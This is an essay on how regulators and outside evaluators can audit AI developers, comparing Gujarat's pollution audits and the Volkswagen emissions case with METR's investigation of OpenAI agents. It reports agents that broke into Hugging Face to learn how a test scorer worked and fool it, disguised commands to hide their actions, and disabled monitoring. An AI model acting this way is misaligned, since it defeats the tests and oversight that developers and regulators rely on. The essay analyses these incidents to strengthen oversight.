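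The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* says that audits were 80% more likely to falsely report compliance when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That understates the gap, because an 80% cut means that false reports were five times as common under the old system. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

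Plants with the reformed audits also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ). The worst polluters made most of the reduction. Presumably those plants expected the regulator to act once it had true readings.

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also relied on a measurement that a second person could repeat. If two technicians sample the same chimney and get very different numbers, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. Repeat checks in AI would therefore work better for narrow evidence than for a general verdict on a developer's safeguards. A second team could rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, or reread a random sample of the logs that the first team had cleared.

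### What the new audit rules borrow

Illinois's law will give officials regular audit reports, but Gujarat had roughly the same duty to commission a yearly audit when its audits were failing. The value of the Illinois reports will depend on who assigns the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

California's two new laws deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies to assess developers. Approval can keep out unqualified firms, and a register makes it easier to follow an auditor's record across clients. But if developers can choose from an approved list, they can still pick the most lenient auditor.

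The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can choose their own. The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its new assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A law that fully copied Gujarat's audit scheme would charge developers a fee, have a public body assign auditors at random, and have a second team repeat part of the auditors' work. Random assignment would be harder in AI because the same few organisations work with nearly all the leading developers. But even if there were only four qualified auditors for five developers, a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

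### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, METR accepted the company's invitation to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

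OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents, including how they had reasoned and worked together and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. They also did not cover what OpenAI's managers had known, so the investigation was not designed to detect concealment by the company.

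OpenAI provided more records as METR asked for them. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR reported that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, extending a two-day visit to six days in all. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. After removing overlaps, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, more than four times the original number. It also had the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files.

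METR looked for gaps in the transcripts by comparing them with messages from the board. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor can use this method wherever one record should match another, although in this case both records came from OpenAI.

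In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Because of an unintended defect in the test, many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the transcript check.

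METR also measured how much the agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made one command appear to run while another ran in its place. All the examples METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed cleverer ones.

Most transcripts were extremely long, so METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious, and a second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied, but doubted that METR would have noticed if it had. The team also could not run the internal model that powered about 95% of the attackers,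 because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It stood by those conclusions but admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that METR's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill and that nobody should call such a report independent. That goes too far, since the report contradicted OpenAI's first account and METR disclosed weaknesses in its own work. But METR's reliance on OpenAI for access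 does show that an auditor can depend on a company that doesn't pay it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR's work informed the company's analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, so they can follow a question from one record to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication, which makes sense for a security flaw but also means the public learns of the problem later.

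Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using press reports and the organisations' own announcements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
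| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI decides on each further request |
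| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information outside certain categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrowly defined redactions | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public material, and no results on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. But even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

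OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

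Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but regards the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may well make the models safer, but a regulator could not treat it as an audit.

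The restriction on Transluce's publications matters most for hidden risks. Transluce may examine an internal model, but can't publish what it finds.

### Can an evaluator tell a regulator?

The terms Transluce has published mention no right to report a finding privately to an authority. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full report. It is a useful check on executives, but it is part of the organisation being examined.

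Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes it harder for OpenAI staff to pass on a warning. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a danger in confidence would have to go elsewhere. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that information is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

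For an evaluator to report without the company's permission, the contract's confidentiality clause would have to allow disclosures to named authorities. The contract would also have to let the evaluator report without warning the company first and hand over unredacted evidence. It could also forbid the company from withdrawing access in response. Under those terms, the hypothetical evaluator Lena could tell California's attorney general about a poorly guarded biological model without breaking her firm's agreement.

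A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, so an evaluator that reports a client may lose its next assignment. Legislators could protect evaluators better than a contract can by giving them the legal protection that SB 53 gives some employees, and by having someone other than the developer choose the next evaluator. The SEC's rule against gagging clauses already overrides contracts that forbid reporting, but only when an evaluator reports a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors.

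### How much access is enough?

An evaluator with black-box access to a model can send it requests and see only its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it to see what its safeguards were suppressing. Neither kind of access shows how the company made its decisions, so an auditor also needs documents, logs and conversations with staff.

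Brundage proposes four "AI assurance levels" so that readers can tell a superficial audit from a thorough one. They range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom. The team checked its data carefully, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on the company for records.

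Anthropic is developing its own three tiers, which differ in access and in the right to publish. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic describes both organisations as independent evaluators, so a regulator would have to ask which tier each is in before relying on its conclusions.

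### Auditors on the company's own staff

Large companies commonly have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work in practice and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it examines. An AI developer has a particular reason to want one, because internal auditors are employees who can read the trade secrets it keeps from outsiders and who remain at the company after a six-week pilot ends.

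In 2026, OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed a staff warning about poor monitoring, which supports the case for internal auditors. An internal auditor could have compared the company's monitoring rules with what staff were doing and reported the result to directors who had no launch date to meet.

Internal audit can fail for ordinary reasons too. Supervisors judged Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit department ineffective ten months before the bank collapsed. Directors can also keep bad news to themselves. A law could reduce that risk by requiring developers to keep internal audit reports and give them to the regulator on request. Officials would then have a list of known weaknesses to ask about. Outside evaluators could also use the reports, as METR did when Anthropic gave it a draft critique by the company's stress-testing team.

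### Money, staff and false comfort

Some evaluators have commercial reasons to please a developer. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in a company it examines, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Donations alone are unlikely to pay for yearly audits of the whole industry, which makes a central pool like Gujarat's more attractive.

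The shortage of experts is harder to solve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned two or three times as many people to each of the largest US banking groups. Six people can still learn a lot if they sample records at random and concentrate on a few important claims. AI can help them read more, but METR's experience shows that someone must check the AI's work.

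A weak audit can do harm if officials trust it. Suppose developers are hiding 100 serious flaws and a regulator working alone would find 30, leaving 70 hidden. Auditors then start work, and the regulator relies on them and halves its own effort, so it finds only 15% of the flaws they miss. If the auditors find ten flaws, about 77 stay hidden, more than with no audit. If they find 60, only 34 stay hidden. Weak and strong auditors would both give most developers a clean report, which a company can show to worried customers, just as Madoff told investors that the SEC had already examined him. The regulator can tell weak auditors from strong ones only by repeating some of their work.

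## What can be detected without the company's cooperation?

An auditor needs the company to grant access, but the company doesn't control all the evidence. Researchers used evidence outside the company's control to expose Volkswagen, which sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and turned the pollution controls fully on. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the software turned the controls down in normal driving, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which can cause serious breathing problems.

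The researchers who found the gap were studying whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, not looking for fraud. Diesels in Europe were polluting more on the road than in the laboratory, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to answer that question for European governments. Cars built for strict American limits seemed the best ones to test. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the ICCT awarded their team at West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work.

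In spring 2013 the team drove three cars around California, including on motorways, city streets and hills, with portable instruments that measured their exhaust. It also put the two Volkswagens through the official test in the state's laboratory, and checked the portable instruments against the laboratory's. The legal limit was 0.044 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The table gives the results from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

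| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km (half the limit) | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km (about a third of the limit) | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in the hills |

The laboratory results made an innocent explanation less likely, because a car with broken pollution controls should have failed there too. But they didn't show why the same car polluted more on the road than on the test rollers.

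### How Volkswagen came to admit it

The ICCT told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board, and alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. According to a statement of facts published by the US Department of Justice, which Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, supervisors at the company decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. The California board ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues. The company also offered repairs. One software update, presented as an improvement, made the cars better at recognising a test by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

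Volkswagen could not sell a new model without certificates from the regulators. When the regulators threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 diesels, Volkswagen supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing, which took place in July 2015. On 18 August they approved a script for concealing the software at a meeting with the regulators the next day. An employee ignored his instructions and told the California Air Resources Board that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted the cheating on 3 September, 17 months after the West Virginia team first presented its data. The US Department of Justice later announced $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

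The Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015) attributes the admission to the regulators' refusal to approve the 2016 cars. The refusal clearly mattered, but the employee's disobedience may have made the admission come sooner.

Volkswagen's larger diesel engine shows how little a threat can achieve without an independent measurement. In January 2015 the board refused to approve 2016 cars with the 3.0-litre engine until Audi, the subsidiary that made it, confirmed that the engine didn't have the same problem. Audi's staff falsely said so in March, and the board approved the cars the next day. The road study had found the problem only in the smaller engine, so the board had no similar result for the larger one to contradict them.

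According to a letter from the California Air Resources Board (2015), the board tested the larger engine after the September admission, using methods that went beyond the standard sequences. It found cheating software there too. Volkswagen denied this on 2 November, but Audi conceded it 17 days later. The EPA also added screening for such software to its routine checks, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

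The regulators succeeded when they could measure the same thing under conditions that Volkswagen didn't control, and could withhold something it needed.

### Testing public models

Anyone can test a public AI model by opening an account and sending it requests. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An outsider sends 200 of them from ordinary accounts, and 12 get through. If the claim held for those requests, about two would get through on average, and the chance of 12 or more would be about one in a million.

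The developer could reply that the outsider's requests were harder than its own, much as Volkswagen blamed driving patterns. The West Virginia team could answer that because it had also run the official test. An AI tester could do the same if the developer shared the requests behind its 99% figure. The tester would repeat the developer's test, then reword the requests and run it again. If the safeguard blocked 99% of the original requests but only 80% of the reworded ones, it would probably be fitted too closely to the test. Publishing the requests might help attackers, but the developer could give them to a regulator in confidence.

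Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that tests of public products can't reveal what a company runs privately. Such tests therefore can't cover a model used only inside the company, even if that use is dangerous. They add that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and fake the answers, though this may be difficult. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Even an accurate test shows only what a model does, so if a safeguard fails, the tester may not be able to tell whether someone removed it through training or it was never good enough.

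The West Virginia team had possession of the cars it tested, but most AI developers run their models on computers they control and can change a model between tests. Outsiders can fully control the test conditions only when they can download the model and run it themselves.

### Traces in other people's records

An unreleased model can leave evidence outside the company if it acts on other people's systems, as Hugging Face's detection of the July attack showed. Other victims may hold evidence without knowing whose model caused it. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint cites incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases. The complaint puts the total at more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that figure came from OpenAI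 rather than from victims who had compared their records.

An authority could compare reports from different victims. One victim may see only an unfamiliar internet address or a stolen password, but if three companies reported intrusions from the same rented server in the same week, officials could ask the server's owner who had rented it. This would work only if victims noticed the intrusions, kept their logs and knew where to send them.

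Contractors may have fuller records. Irregular, a testing company, ran the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models broke into real companies, so an official with access to its logs might have spotted a shared weakness before either developer did. But a testing company probably wouldn't hand over such records without its clients' consent unless the law required it.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could require providers to report violations on their computers. A provider that failed to report one might then be complicit. But providers can't always see what a customer is doing. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which protects trade secrets by letting customers run programs without exposing them to the provider, but would also hide a violation.

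### What chips and electricity can show

Baker and colleagues propose checking AI developers by accounting for their computing power. They designed the scheme mainly for agreements between states, but a government could also use it to check a company. Organisations with large numbers of AI chips would confidentially declare their computing hardware and what they run on it. Inspectors would check that the declared work was genuine and followed the rules, that known data centres were doing no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre was missing from the declarations.

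The scheme counts computation because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that a company could easily hide them. Power meters on the chips would still help inspectors estimate how much computation the chips had done. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work to check that it was real, then see whether the declared work added up to the estimated total. Devices called network taps could also intercept the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the declaration.

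Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its declared work accounts for 85% of their capacity, but judging by the meters, they ran at 95%. The work of 10,000 chips is then unexplained and could be a secret training run. But if the meters are accurate only to within five percentage points, a developer could hide the work of about 5,000 chips. Using that many for several months would still count as large-scale under the paper's definition, which starts at thousands of chips.

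A developer that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching secret work in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the developer would build a hidden one, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would be about 20%.

Computing records also provide little information about safety. They might show that a company had trained a large model it never declared, but not whether the model was dangerous or its safeguards worked. They would probably not have revealed the leaky sandbox at OpenAI, because the company could have truthfully declared its tests as tests. They would also not reveal a small group of staff misusing a powerful model, since running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training one.

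Most of these methods would need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it, because someone has to install the meters and taps. Without them, outsiders can use satellite images and public information, but Baker and colleagues treat these only as supplements. Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what its owner does with it. Much of the other technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

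### Comparing a company's own documents

Comparing what a developer promised with what it later published takes almost no resources. In California it can also reveal a breach of the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Outsiders made their first accusation within weeks of the law taking effect, using public documents. When legislators removed compulsory audits from the bill in September 2025, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* had predicted that catching a company breaking its safety plan would depend almost entirely on insiders.

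OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, described the coding model as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models, including protection against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put this protection in place before release, according to Fortune (2026).

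OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not demonstrated that ability. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but a company that explains a rule in the same document that reports its compliance can fit the rule to what it did. The public documents show that there was a dispute, but an official would need OpenAI's internal records to see how its staff had understood the rule before the launch.

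The Hugging Face attack raised a more serious question about the same framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes its highest level, "Critical". A model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks on them.
- It devises and carries out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

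OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several safety advocates argued that the models behind the attack seemed to qualify, since they had exploited an unknown flaw to escape and then attacked another company without human direction. The Midas Project's founder agreed, based on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, but accepted that the wording left room for doubt. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after its review.

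The July attack also made OpenAI's February defence less convincing for later models. The attacking models had reportedly worked by themselves for days, so OpenAI could hardly say that they lacked long-range autonomy. An authority that keeps a company's past explanations can compare them with later events in this way.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler complaint, reported in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). In a second framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to give every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The group found no such levels in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it complied with the law, that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, and that the May document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements.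 It had used the Preparedness Framework to rate Astra Critical for cyber risk, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. An official could ask OpenAI whether it assigned the missing levels, though their absence from the documents doesn't show that the models were unsafe or that OpenAI never assessed them.

Comparing a company's promises with its later publications favours companies that promise little, and a developer that publishes its failures provides evidence that can be used against it. In its lawsuit, California contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with its later publications, including an October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says its detailed reports are part of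 a transparent effort to deal with the problem.

### Making the company explain the gap

Regulators could refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new cars, but no US authority has a comparable power over AI models. The European Commission can take a model off the market, which would put pressure on a company that needs European customers, at least over models it plans to release.

California is trying to get similar leverage through the courts. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged conduct, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Even if the court counted all 80 incidents as violations by both named defendants, those penalties would total only $400,000, so the order and the profits matter much more. Unless a judge orders it to stop, OpenAI can keep releasing models while California tries to prove its case, whereas Volkswagen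 had to satisfy the regulators before it could sell its 2016 diesels.
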